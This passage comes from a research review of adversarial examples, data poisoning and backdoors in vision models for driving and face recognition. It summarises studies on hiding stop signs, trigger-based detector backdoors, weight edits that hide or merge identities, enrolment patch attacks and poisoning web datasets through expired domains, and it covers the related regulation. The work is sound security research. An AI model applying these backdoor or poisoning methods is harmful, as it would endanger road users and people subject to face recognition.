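|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
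| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Overall, the attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations (6.67%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE failed in all ten of its combinations, although it had the highest original rate (89.8%) and had once worked on an unidentified commercial car.

However, the two successful attacks, RP₂ computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three drives. RP₂'s original transfer rate was only 18.9%, so C2's stop sign recognition was more vulnerable to this pattern than that of the academic models. The low average across cars therefore understates the risk to C2's owners.

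Three drives per combination is also a small sample. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this counts every car sold by the five brands, and the team tested only four models.

Patterns made on two CNNs rarely worked on these cars. The architectures of the commercial systems are unknown, so the cars may or may not use transformers. The results also don't show whether patterns made on a ViT would work better.

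### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the low success rate. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C1 never behaved as if the sign were still there, but C2, C3 and C4 always did. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for only about three seconds, whereas the other three systems kept it until the car had passed the sign's location.

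With such a memory, one correct detection defeats a hiding attack. Suppose that a car records 20 frames as it approaches, that each frame is independent, and that a single detection is enough to store the sign. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames has to succeed in all 20:

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

It works only about 12% of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs just one success. If it works in only 10% of frames, the chance of at least one success is

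$$1-(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The weaker attack is now about seven times as likely to affect the car.

Successive frames look alike, so they are not independent. If an attack worked either in every frame of a drive or in none, the success rates would stay at 90% and 10%. Real systems probably fall between this case and full independence.

Wang and colleagues use a more general version. They divide the approach of length *d* into *n* equal stretches and measure the share *f<sub>i</sub>* of frames in which the attack hides the sign in each. If the car travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to store a sign, it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so, and the hiding attack succeeds with probability

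$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

For example, RP₂ hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed for in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. On average, it hid the sign in 56.8% of frames across six distance ranges. If the vehicle is travelling at 30 miles per hour and needs half a second to store the sign, the formula gives the attack a success rate of about 2%. Wang and colleagues calculate an average success rate of 6.6% over a range of speeds and storage times.

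Memory makes appearing attacks more effective. A version of SIB that creates a false stop sign has a calculated success rate of 87.6% when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, and 64.2% on average when the attack is transferred to six other detectors. For SIB's hiding attack, the rates are 45.1% and 12.4%. These are predictions from measurements on academic models, since the team tried only hiding attacks on the cars.

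The tests on the cars themselves give the memory explanation less support. C1 resisted every attack without such a memory, and both successful attacks were against C2, which had one. The scoring may explain some of this, because an attack counted as a failure if C1 displayed the stop sign even briefly before passing it. Other differences between the systems must also matter.

The slow speed probably made the attacks harder too. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than four at 30, so the cars had many more chances to recognise the sign than they would have in traffic.

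### Backdoors set off by everyday objects

A backdoor attacker can train a detector to respond to a trigger in the varied conditions on the road. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Detector Collapse* that triggers with a fixed pattern rarely worked in the physical world. They instead used natural objects, such as a basketball, and varied the trigger's appearance during training. Their attack assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process, for example as a company that trains models for others.

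Most earlier backdoors in detectors caused an error close to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues designed two versions of an attack meant to disable the detector across the whole image. SPONGE trains the model to report many objects that aren't there. It rewards the model for treating more regions as objects, with higher confidence and smaller boxes. Small boxes overlap less, so the detector removes fewer of them as duplicates. The extra boxes also slow the system down, which matters in a car that has to react in time. BLINDING trains the model to treat everything as background.

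The attack cut Faster R-CNN's performance on VOC, a standard set of photographs, by about 99.9%. Faster R-CNN is a CNN, so this result isn't evidence about transformers specifically. SPONGE would also need changes to work on DETR, which has no step for removing duplicates and makes a fixed number of predictions per image.

*DETOUR*, by Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), does target DETR, in a version that starts with a ResNet-18. A trigger seen by a moving camera changes in size, position and angle. The first of these follows from distance: an object of width *W* at distance *Z* appears

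$$w=\frac{FW}{Z}$$

pixels wide, where *F* is the camera's focal length in pixels. A mug that is 50 pixels wide at two metres is only 25 pixels wide at four metres and 10 at ten.

Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor with a 50-pixel trigger in the top left corner of each image, then tested it with triggers of 10 to 100 pixels in the same corner. At the original size, the attack success rate (ASR) was 87% when the trigger replaced the pixels beneath it and 76% when they added it to the image at double strength. The ASR fell noticeably at other sizes. A backdoor trained on a trigger seen at one distance is therefore less reliable when the trigger object is nearer or farther away.

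The trigger's position mattered even more. For triggers of 10 to 40 pixels placed only in the top left corner during training, the ASR averaged about 4% over 144 positions across the image. So the trigger radiating effect, which let a faint trigger work in most positions on a plain ViT, was largely local in DETR.

Within an 80-pixel square around the corner, the average rose from 12.8% for a 10-pixel trigger to 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger triggers work better locally. But a 50-pixel trigger can move by at most 30 pixels inside that square, so it always overlaps the place where the model learned it, while a 10-pixel trigger can move by up to 70 pixels, well clear of that place.

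The viewing angle causes a similar problem, because the convolutional layers are highly sensitive to the direction of edges, which changes when an object turns. DETOUR addresses all three problems in training. The attacker photographs a mug from several angles and inserts it into the training images at various sizes and positions, so that the model learns to respond to the mug across different angles, sizes and positions. Liu and colleagues report that, under their default strategy, attacks were 36.62% more effective across six goals, such as making objects disappear or creating false ones. The new training also increased the radiating effect by 70.81% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

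If the trigger is a mug, one could appear in front of the camera by chance and reveal the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker would choose a rare object, which works more like a secret key.

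## What do these attacks do to face recognition?

Researchers have made face recognition systems match the faces of different people and fail to recognize people they should. The most practical attack corrupts a stored face without changing the network, and it has fooled commercial access devices using printed patterns. The studies that name their face models all used CNNs, so they are only indirect evidence about ViTs.

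### Matching faces by angle

A traffic sign classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a face recognition system has to recognise people who were not in its training data. It therefore uses a network that turns each face into a vector called an embedding. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) studies a version of Google's FaceNet, a CNN that turns an image of 160 by 160 pixels (76,800 numbers) into an embedding of 512 numbers. Training pulls the embeddings of one person together and pushes those of different people apart, so each person's embeddings end up in a narrow cone of directions, nearly perpendicular to other people's cones.

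Two images *x* and *x'* count as the same person if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings reaches a threshold τ:

$$\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big)=\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x')}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x')\|}\ge\tau$$

To enrol a new person, the operator only has to store an embedding of their face, the template. The network needs no further training.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes verification, which compares one face with one template, from identification, which searches for a face among many. Identification needs a stricter threshold for declaring a match. If one comparison in 1,000 wrongly matches two strangers, and comparisons are independent, about 63% of people who are not in a database of 1,000 templates will falsely match at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

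To impersonate someone, an attacker has to raise their similarity to that person's template above the threshold τ. To evade a match (also called obfuscation or dodging), they have to lower their similarity to their own template below τ. Evasion is usually easier because many directions lead away from a template, but only one leads towards a particular victim. Raising τ makes evasion easier and impersonation harder.

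| Use | Comparison | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocking | Verification | A stranger opens the phone | The phone stays locked |
| Border gate | Verification against the passport photo | A traveller uses someone else's passport | The gate rejects a genuine passport holder |
| Watchlist camera | Identification | The camera flags the wrong person | A wanted person passes unnoticed |

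Evasion can also defeat checks for duplicate documents. Kilany and Mahfouz mention systems that stop people from getting several driving licences or passports under different names. An applicant who evades the match could get a second licence or passport.

### Perturbations that reach unseen matchers

In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, Li and Shao (2025) computed perturbations on one CNN matcher and tested them on others. They first ran the momentum attack, a standard transfer method, between FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. Averaged over the 12 pairs of different models, evasion succeeded 70% of the time and impersonation 48%. Success varied widely between pairs. Impersonation images made on FaceNet fooled ArcFace 23.9% of the time, while those made on SphereFace fooled CosFace 81.0%.

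Li and Shao noticed that the models relied on different parts of the face, so an attack on one model might spend its effort on features that another ignores. The "attention" in their title is a map of gradients and has nothing to do with self-attention. As the momentum attack changes an image, the substitute model starts to rely on other facial features. Their method adds up the gradients from *N* steps of this process:

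$$I=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial \cos\big(f(x_k),f(x_{\text{ref}})\big)}{\partial h_k}$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is the image after *k* steps, *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the photograph it is compared with, and *h<sub>k</sub>* holds the features in a middle layer. The attacker then starts again from the clean image and changes the features in proportion to *I*, which disturbs most of the face at once. With random resizing as well, average success rose to 81% for evasion and 58% for impersonation.

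How the target was trained may matter more than its architecture. When Li and Shao used four CNN designs trained with the same loss function, even the plain momentum attack averaged 83% and 77%.

### The effect of cropping and resizing

A face recognition system finds the face in a photograph, crops it and resizes it before passing it to the matcher. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how these steps affect an attack. The attacker knew the matcher, an ArcFace CNN, but not always the face detector. The study covered only evasion, using 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities.

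The table gives the success rate, in per cent, of LowKey, an attack designed to help people protect their photographs from face recognition. Each row is the detector the attacker used, and each column is the detector in the target system.

| Attacker's detector | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | CenterFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 66 | 96 | 94 |
| OpenCV | 94 | 100 | 97 | 92 |
| Dlib | 53 | 23 | 100 | 83 |
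| CenterFace | 58 | 22 | 80 | 100 |

A different detector reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to as little as 22%. Croft and colleagues attribute this to the crop, which changes the parts of the face the matcher relies on. But the size of the crop difference explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

The thresholds also affect how often the attacks succeed. The attack made with CenterFace succeeded 80% of the time when the system used Dlib and 22% when it used OpenCV, even though the average similarity to the person's other photographs was higher with Dlib (0.41) than with OpenCV (0.36). This happened because the study set a separate threshold for each detector. Each threshold let 5% of comparisons between strangers match, which is very lenient. At the stricter thresholds of a real access system, more of these evasion attacks would probably succeed.

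The resizing method made little difference. One exception was the momentum attack computed with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of averaging them. This attack failed whichever resizing method the target system used, leaving the altered face at least 87% similar to the original.

An attack loses some strength even when the attacker knows the detector, because the perturbation slightly moves the box that the detector draws around the face, and the crop no longer fits the attack exactly. For LowKey with MTCNN, this raised the similarity between the altered and original image from −0.58 to −0.30, which is still far too low for a match.

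An attacker can prepare for an unknown detector by averaging the loss over several crops and resizings. This raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90% when the attacker started with MTCNN and the system used OpenCV. The attacker drew the crops from a software library that included the system's detector, so the gain might be smaller against a detector outside that library.

### Glasses and makeup as triggers

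*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an ordinary accessory could work as a backdoor trigger. The attacker is an insider who adds a few images to a company's training set without knowing the model or seeing the other images. About 50 poisoned samples among 600,000 (0.008%) gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. Different people could then pass as an employee the attacker had chosen by wearing a particular pair of reading glasses, while another pair had no effect.

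The models predate vision transformers. They were also classifiers with a fixed list of people, so the attacker could label the poisoned images as the victim. A system that compares face embeddings has no output class for someone who enrols after training.

Makeup is a harder trigger to spot than an odd pair of glasses because people commonly wear it. The 2024 MakeupAttack backdoor uses lipstick, eyeliner or blush as its trigger. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried to find such triggers by asking five general-purpose vision-language models whether a photograph contained anything suspicious, and flagged the image if at least three models did.

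On two sets of 100 face photographs, the vote was right for 95% and 99% of images. It caught all 27 poisoned images and wrongly flagged six of the 173 clean ones. With so few poisoned images, a method that catches only 90% of them would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time. The best single model, GPT-4.1, made no mistakes on either set, so voting did not improve on it. The prompt also listed lipstick, blush, eyeshadow, stickers and glasses as things to look for, which helps less against a trigger the defender has not thought of.

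The paper's headline figure of 100% refers to a second step, which repairs flagged images. This step uses PGD to change the pixels until a classifier trained only on clean data gives the correct name. The method allowed changes of up to 55% and 66% of the full colour range on the two face sets, and with changes that large, PGD can make an undefended classifier output almost any label. The repair also needs the correct name in advance, which is what a face recognition system has to find out.

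### Backdoors in embedding matchers

An attacker can still poison a matcher that has no fixed list of people. In *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) added a trigger to photographs of many people and labelled them all with the same false identity. The network learned to place faces with the trigger in one region of the embedding space. An insider then enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who wears it matches the insider's template.

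This attack worked almost every time on five CNNs when 5% of the training images were poisoned, about 600 times the share in the glasses experiment. Clean-label poisoning was less reliable, even at a rate of 30%.

A trigger that matches every enrolled person would be more dangerous, since it needs no insider. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes Guo and colleagues' "master key" attack, which had an ASR above 90% at a poisoning rate of 1%. The attacker controlled the whole training process. The network gave a yes-or-no answer for each pair of faces and was 94% accurate on clean data. On the more modern matchers that Le Roux and colleagues tested, the ASR of this type of attack never exceeded 15.2%.

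The geometry of the embeddings suggests a reason. If the templates *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>N</sub>* are perpendicular vectors of length 1, any other vector *v* of length 1 satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v\cdot e_i)^2\le 1$$

A match with template *i* requires *v*·*e<sub>i</sub>* ≥ τ, so if the templates are perpendicular, *v* can match at most 1/τ² people, or eight at a threshold of 0.35. This limit is approximate because real templates are only roughly perpendicular, but one face cannot lie close to everyone when training has spread people this far apart.

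### A matcher that fails on one person

Zehavi and colleagues planted a backdoor that needs no trigger. The attacker downloads a public face model, edits its last weight matrix, and publishes the result as an improved version. To hide one person, the attacker averages the embeddings of some of that person's photographs to get a direction *v* of length 1, then removes this direction from the matrix, as Karayalçin and colleagues did with a trigger's direction in a ViT.

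Each photograph's embedding has a large part along *v*, which all the photographs share, and a smaller part that differs between them. Suppose the shared part has length 0.85 and the smaller parts are perpendicular to one another. Two photographs then have a similarity of 0.85² ≈ 0.72. Removing the shared part reduces the similarity to zero, so the matcher treats them as photographs of different people.

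Removing the component along *v* barely affects the recognition of other people, because a stranger's 512-dimensional embedding typically has a component of only about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04 in that direction.

The edited FaceNet failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity in 97.0 to 98.3% of cases, depending on the celebrity. Editing one model to hide all ten celebrities lowered its accuracy on other people only from 99.35% to 98.87%. Such an edit could keep a wanted person from triggering watchlist alerts, or stop police from linking sightings of that person from different street cameras.

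A related edit merges two people by removing the difference between their average directions. The edited model matched photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. At a border gate, that error would let one travel on the other's passport. The merging attack's average success fell from 94.8% to 77.5% when the operator set the threshold using pairs of similar-looking strangers.

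This backdoor responds to the bare face, so border officers can't stop it by asking a traveller to take off glasses, and methods that search for a trigger have nothing to find. A defender could check whether the last matrix has lost a dimension, but Zehavi and colleagues describe a version of the edit that hides this sign.

### Attacking the enrolled face

In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) object that outsiders can rarely tamper with a commercial face model's training data, so they attack enrolment instead. An insider enrols while wearing a printed patch over the eye region. For example, a student who is allowed to upload a new photograph to a university's door system could submit one showing the patch. Anyone who later wears the same patch can get in as that student. The researchers call this a backdoor, but it changes only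 a stored template, not the model.

The attacker computes the patch *p* mainly by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\cos\big(f(x\oplus p),\,f(x_{\text{insider}}\oplus p)\big)$$

where ⊕ means wearing the patch and the average runs over about 50 faces from the internet. An ordinary adversarial patch has to move the attacker's face towards one particular template. Here both faces contain the patch, so it only has to cover the features that distinguish them and supply strong ones of its own.

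This makes the attack much less dependent on the target model. Patches made on MobileFace, a small CNN, worked on five other CNNs in 92% to almost 100% of cases. When the insider enrolled with a bare face and only the attacker wore a patch, the success rate on the same models ranged from 0.2% to 85.5%.

The researchers then tested five commercial face recognition services. With digital images, the attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on three of them, and 42.7% and 18.6% on the other two. With printed patches at both enrolment and login, the rates were 96%, 96%, 56%, 32% and 8%. Each printed-patch rate comes from 25 pairs, formed from five insiders and five attackers, so one unusual face could change it considerably.

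Attackers also fooled three access devices that have built-in checks for live faces. With up to three tries to adjust the patch, they fooled one device in all 25 cases and another in five. For the third, the paper gives both 13 out of 25 and 42%, which do not agree. When the attackers also wore a medical face mask, which the devices are supposed to allow, all three devices accepted them every time. The mask hid most of the face that the patch had left visible.

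Chen, Shen and colleagues tried adversarial training as a defence, but the matcher's accuracy collapsed before the attack stopped working. They recommend checking for patches and live faces during enrolment, and asking people to remove masks at login. In their survey, users said staff rarely supervised either step.

### One compromised model in the chain

A complete system contains several networks. A detector finds the face and its landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth, and software uses these to straighten it. A spoof detector then rejects printed photographs and replayed videos before the matcher compares the face with a template. Le Roux and colleagues put a backdoor in one network at a time, in 20 combinations of CNN detectors, spoof detectors and matchers, and measured how often an impersonation survived the whole chain:

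$$\text{survival}=P_{\text{detected}}\times P_{\text{accepted as live}}\times P_{\text{matched}}$$

For example, if the system detects 98% of triggered faces, accepts 20% of those as live and matches 98% of the accepted faces, the attack survives in only 19% of cases. Attacks on the matcher that used small square triggers had this problem, because the clean spoof detector accepted only about 20% of the triggered faces. It accepted more faces when the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole face, and the attack then survived in up to 71.3% of cases in the combination the paper describes in most detail.

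The formula counts the spoof check once, although the insider has to pass it at enrolment too. If the insider had only one try, a pass rate of 20% would give a 4% chance that both faces pass. But someone allowed to enrol can probably try again.

A backdoor in the face detector could be more effective than one in the matcher, and an operator who inspects only the matcher would miss it. Le Roux and colleagues trained the detector to report landmarks rotated by 30 degrees whenever the trigger appeared. The software then used these landmarks to straighten the face, which produced a distorted crop unlike anything in the later networks' training data. In one combination of networks, the spoof detector accepted 97.6% of these crops as live. The clean matcher also rated them as similar to one another, and up to 93.4% of attacks survived.

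Backdoored spoof detectors accepted up to 100% of triggered fakes when tested alone. In the full chain, the wave pattern still worked in up to 82.5% of cases and a glasses trigger in 52.5%. The TrojanNN trigger, an optimised square, stopped working, probably because straightening the face damaged its pattern. All these triggers were digital, so a printed version would also have to work after being captured by a camera.

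These attackers falsely labelled fakes that contained the trigger as "live". *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) instead proposes hiding features of a fake face in a genuine photograph, without any change that a person would notice.

### From CNNs to transformer matchers

Of these attacks, the weight edit is the most likely to carry over to a ViT. It depends only on the last matrix and how the embeddings are arranged, and a ViT trained to match faces by angle would need a similar arrangement. Karayalçin and colleagues have shown that removing one direction from a ViT's weights can leave the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged.

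The enrolment attack could work too, since any matcher must rely on whatever part of the face remains visible. Splitting a face image of 112 by 112 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives only 49 tokens, so a trigger that covers a tenth of the image fills about five. Those tokens might attract attention as adversarial patches do in other ViTs, but the CNN results cannot show how strongly.

Cropping may weaken some attacks on ViTs more than Croft and colleagues found it weakened attacks on a CNN. A one-pixel shift made Gu, Tresp and Qin's finished patches almost useless against DeiT-S, and straightening a face moves, rotates and rescales every pixel.

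Li and Shao's transfer rates are the least likely to hold for ViTs, because the substitute and the target were both CNNs, and attacks usually transfer less well from a CNN to a ViT than from one CNN to another.

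## Which attackers are realistic in driving and biometric identification?

An outsider can get altered images into some public training datasets for as little as $60, and anyone who publishes a model can pass a backdoor on to people who build on that model. Someone standing beside a road sign may need no special access to attack a particular product, and someone attacking a door system may need only ordinary access, such as permission to upload a new photograph. European rules require some companies to guard against such attacks, but neither Article 15 of the EU's AI Act nor UN Regulation 155 sets a score that a model must reach.

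### Buying a place in a public dataset

Most poisoning studies assume the attacker can already alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could gain that access. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption or a name for each picture. Users download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the list was published. If a website's domain name has expired, an attacker can buy it and put a different picture at the listed address.

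The table shows how much of five datasets an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. The last two columns give minimum figures.

| Dataset | Content | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Captioned pictures | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| CC-3M | Captioned pictures | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | Named faces | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
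| FaceScrub | Named faces | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig | Named faces | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

An attacker spending $60 a year could control at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests, without serving altered images. CC-3M had at least 29 downloads a month and VGG Face at least three. Across all the datasets, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads during the study.

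The attacker cannot change the caption but can make it false by replacing the picture. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by training a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify one chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. The attack targeted only that picture and used no trigger, so the test doesn't show that 1,000 images would be enough for a backdoor.

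Buying expired domains is less useful against face matchers. The embedding backdoor that Le Roux and colleagues tested worked reliably when 5% of the training images were poisoned, all labelled with one false identity. For VGG Face, that would be 130,000 images. The dataset's expired domains hold fewer than that in total, and those images show many different people. The glasses backdoor needed only about 50 images, but they had to be labelled with the victim's name, and public face datasets consist mostly of celebrities, not a company's employees.

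Driving datasets such as nuScenes come from cameras on the collector's own vehicles, so an attacker cannot poison them by buying web domains. The attacker would have to poison the web images used to pretrain an encoder and hope that a carmaker uses that encoder.

A dataset's publisher can prevent the domain attack by listing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets originally studied adopted the integrity checks the team recommended, but three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes, but nearly all the download tools ignored them.

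Strict checking also discards images that changed for harmless reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M, or 45%, differed noticeably from the originals.

### Tampered models and secret weights

Publishing a tampered model takes less effort than poisoning a dataset, because the attacker controls the whole training process. The backdoor can survive when someone else fine-tunes the model. Gu and colleagues showed this with Swedish traffic signs, although the backdoor became less reliable. Abbasi and colleagues describe later attacks that alter the weights layer by layer to make the backdoor harder to erase.

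They also describe models that contain no working backdoor when the victim receives them. The attacker trains the model so that flipping a single bit in memory later switches the backdoor on. A buyer who tests the model before the bit is flipped would find no working backdoor, but the attacker also needs a way to disturb the memory of the computer that runs the model.

Companies that train a model jointly face a similar risk. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the weights. One malicious participant can use these changes to put a backdoor into the shared model. Several working together can each contribute part of the trigger pattern, which makes their changes harder to spot.

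It is unclear how often outsiders can get the weights of a deployed system. A car or door reader that anyone can buy may store its model on the device. Regulators consider it possible to extract software from vehicles. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle cybersecurity rules, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), list the extraction of proprietary software as a threat and prescribe access controls against it.

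An online face recognition service can keep its weights on its own servers. But if it uses a public encoder, an attacker already has a good substitute model for computing transfer attacks.

### Demonstrations, crimes and ordinary spoofing

The attacks described earlier, on four production cars, three access devices and several commercial recognition services, were all demonstrations by researchers. They show that some products are vulnerable, but not that criminals use these methods.

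Carlini and colleagues looked for real attackers by searching for domains that had changed owner and served different pictures from those in the original dataset. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, owned by a domain trader who answered every request with an advertisement. They also checked a few thousand LAION-400M domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. The search covered one poisoning method and two datasets, so it provides little evidence about poisoning by other routes and none about attacks on cars or face matchers in use.

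In ordinary spoofing, someone holds up a photograph of the victim or wears a mask of their face. The matcher correctly finds a match because the features are the victim's, but the check for a live person fails. An adversarial pattern makes the matcher accept a face that people would recognise as someone else's. Fraud with a printed photograph is therefore not evidence that criminals use adversarial attacks, although the victim suffers the same harm.

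Someone with no knowledge of machine learning can hide a stop sign from both cars and human drivers by covering it with a bag. An adversarial sticker has the advantage that people can still read the sign, so the attack may go unreported.

### Four attackers compared

The table compares four attackers by who would suffer, how far the attack would spread and which check would most likely catch it.

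| Attacker | Target | Who is harmed | Does it repeat? | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by with a printed object | Vehicle | People in and near the car | On each car of a vulnerable model that passes the object | Comparison with maps, memory and other sensors |
| Passer-by with a printed object | Face recognition | The person impersonated, or the public if a wanted person gets through | Mainly for the person wearing it | Spoof detection and staff at the entrance |
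| Remote user with query access | Vehicle | People in and near the car | Only if someone then places the pattern on the road | The same as for a passer-by |
| Remote user with query access | Face recognition | The account holder | Usually one account at a time | A limit on attempts |
| Supplier of data or weights | Vehicle | People near any car with the model | Across the fleet, wherever the trigger appears | Comparison with an independently trained model |
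| Supplier of data or weights | Face recognition | Anyone who relies on the matcher | In every database that uses the model | Comparison with an independently trained model |
| Insider | Vehicle | People near any car with the altered software | Across the fleet after an update | A second person's review of data and weights |
| Insider | Face recognition | The organisation and its members | One template, or all of them if the insider can edit the model | Supervised enrolment |

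The passer-by needs no access to the system but has little control over the result. The sticker attacks described earlier failed on three of the four production cars, but a passer-by's sticker could still reach a vulnerable car model by chance. If 5,000 cars pass the sign each day and 2% are that model, 100 vulnerable cars a day will encounter the pattern.

To impersonate someone to a face recognition system, a passer-by has to wear a conspicuous patch in front of the camera. These patches work much better against some face matchers than others, so an attacker who hasn't tested the system can't predict whether a patch will work. Someone who only wants to avoid being matched to a watchlist may need just a hat and a medical mask.

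A remote user normally can't submit pictures to a car, because the car takes them with its own cameras. An attacker who owned the same model of car could test a pattern by driving past it and reading the dashboard. But Fernandez and colleagues used about 6,000 queries for each of their roadside patches, which would take 100 hours at one drive a minute, and a dashboard gives much less information than a model's confidence scores. It is more practical to compute the pattern on public models and hope that it transfers to the car.

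Remote attacks are more realistic against face recognition services that accept uploaded photographs. A query attack like the one Mahmood and colleagues tested can take up to 10,000 attempts per image. If a service allowed five attempts an hour, 10,000 would take 83 days, and the service could also look for long series of nearly identical pictures. Such limits help less against transfer attacks, which can work on the first attempt.

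A supplier who backdoors a model can affect far more systems than someone who alters a single sign, and doesn't need to know which products will use the model. On the road, however, most backdoors need a trigger in front of each camera, so the supplier would need accomplices near the road or a trigger common enough to appear by chance. Face recognition is easier to attack because the person who benefits can bring the trigger, and the weight edit by Zehavi and colleagues needs no trigger.

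A matching hash proves only that the buyer has the file the supplier released, so it gives no protection against a dishonest supplier. Running a second model from a different source could reveal a backdoor when the two disagree about a scene or a face, but not if both use the same tampered encoder.

An engineer at a car company may be able to alter training images, or the model itself before an update goes out. The vehicles would accept this update as genuine because it comes from the company's own server. Regulation 155 lists both abuse of server access by staff and tampering with software before an update as threats.

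For face recognition, the insider could be anyone allowed to enrol. The printed-patch attack on enrolment lets an accomplice enter wherever the insider is allowed, but gives no access to other people's accounts. It also leaves a trail, because the system records the accomplice's visits under the insider's name. Staff who looked at the enrolment photograph would probably notice the patch.

### What Article 15 requires

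Article 15 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

The article sets no test or minimum score, and only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article does not specifically require them to state its accuracy under attack. A buyer might therefore see a high accuracy on clean images for a model that fails on nearly every attacked image.

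*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in machine learning research, "robustness" covers unwanted changes in a model's output from both adversarial and non-adversarial causes. Article 15 of the Act, however, deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and with deliberate attacks in another, under cybersecurity. A provider's claim that a system is robust may therefore refer only to ordinary faults.

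None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also allows a system to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

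Many face recognition systems will remain outside Article 15. The biometric list in Annex III, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers remote identification but excludes systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be. The European Commission gives stadium cameras that identify offenders after an incident as an example of a high-risk system. Phone unlocking, bank logins and office access control are not high-risk. The biometric rules would therefore cover many systems that search for a wanted person, but not door systems like the one Chen, Shen and colleagues fooled.

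Cars are also largely outside Article 15, although their AI can be safety-critical. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* guidance uses lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a malfunction could steer a car into a collision. But the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle laws, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly. Future rules made under one of those laws must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account", according to the provision on the Commission's *Article 109* page.

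### What vehicle rules and standards require

Regulation 155 already applies to vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the way it manages cybersecurity. For each type of vehicle, it must also assess the risks, including those from suppliers, and then protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. The approval authority then tests a vehicle, either alone or with the manufacturer, concentrating on the risks the assessment rated high.

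The regulation's list of threats includes compromised parts, interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example of manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The list does not mention poisoned training data or adversarial images, although manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk.

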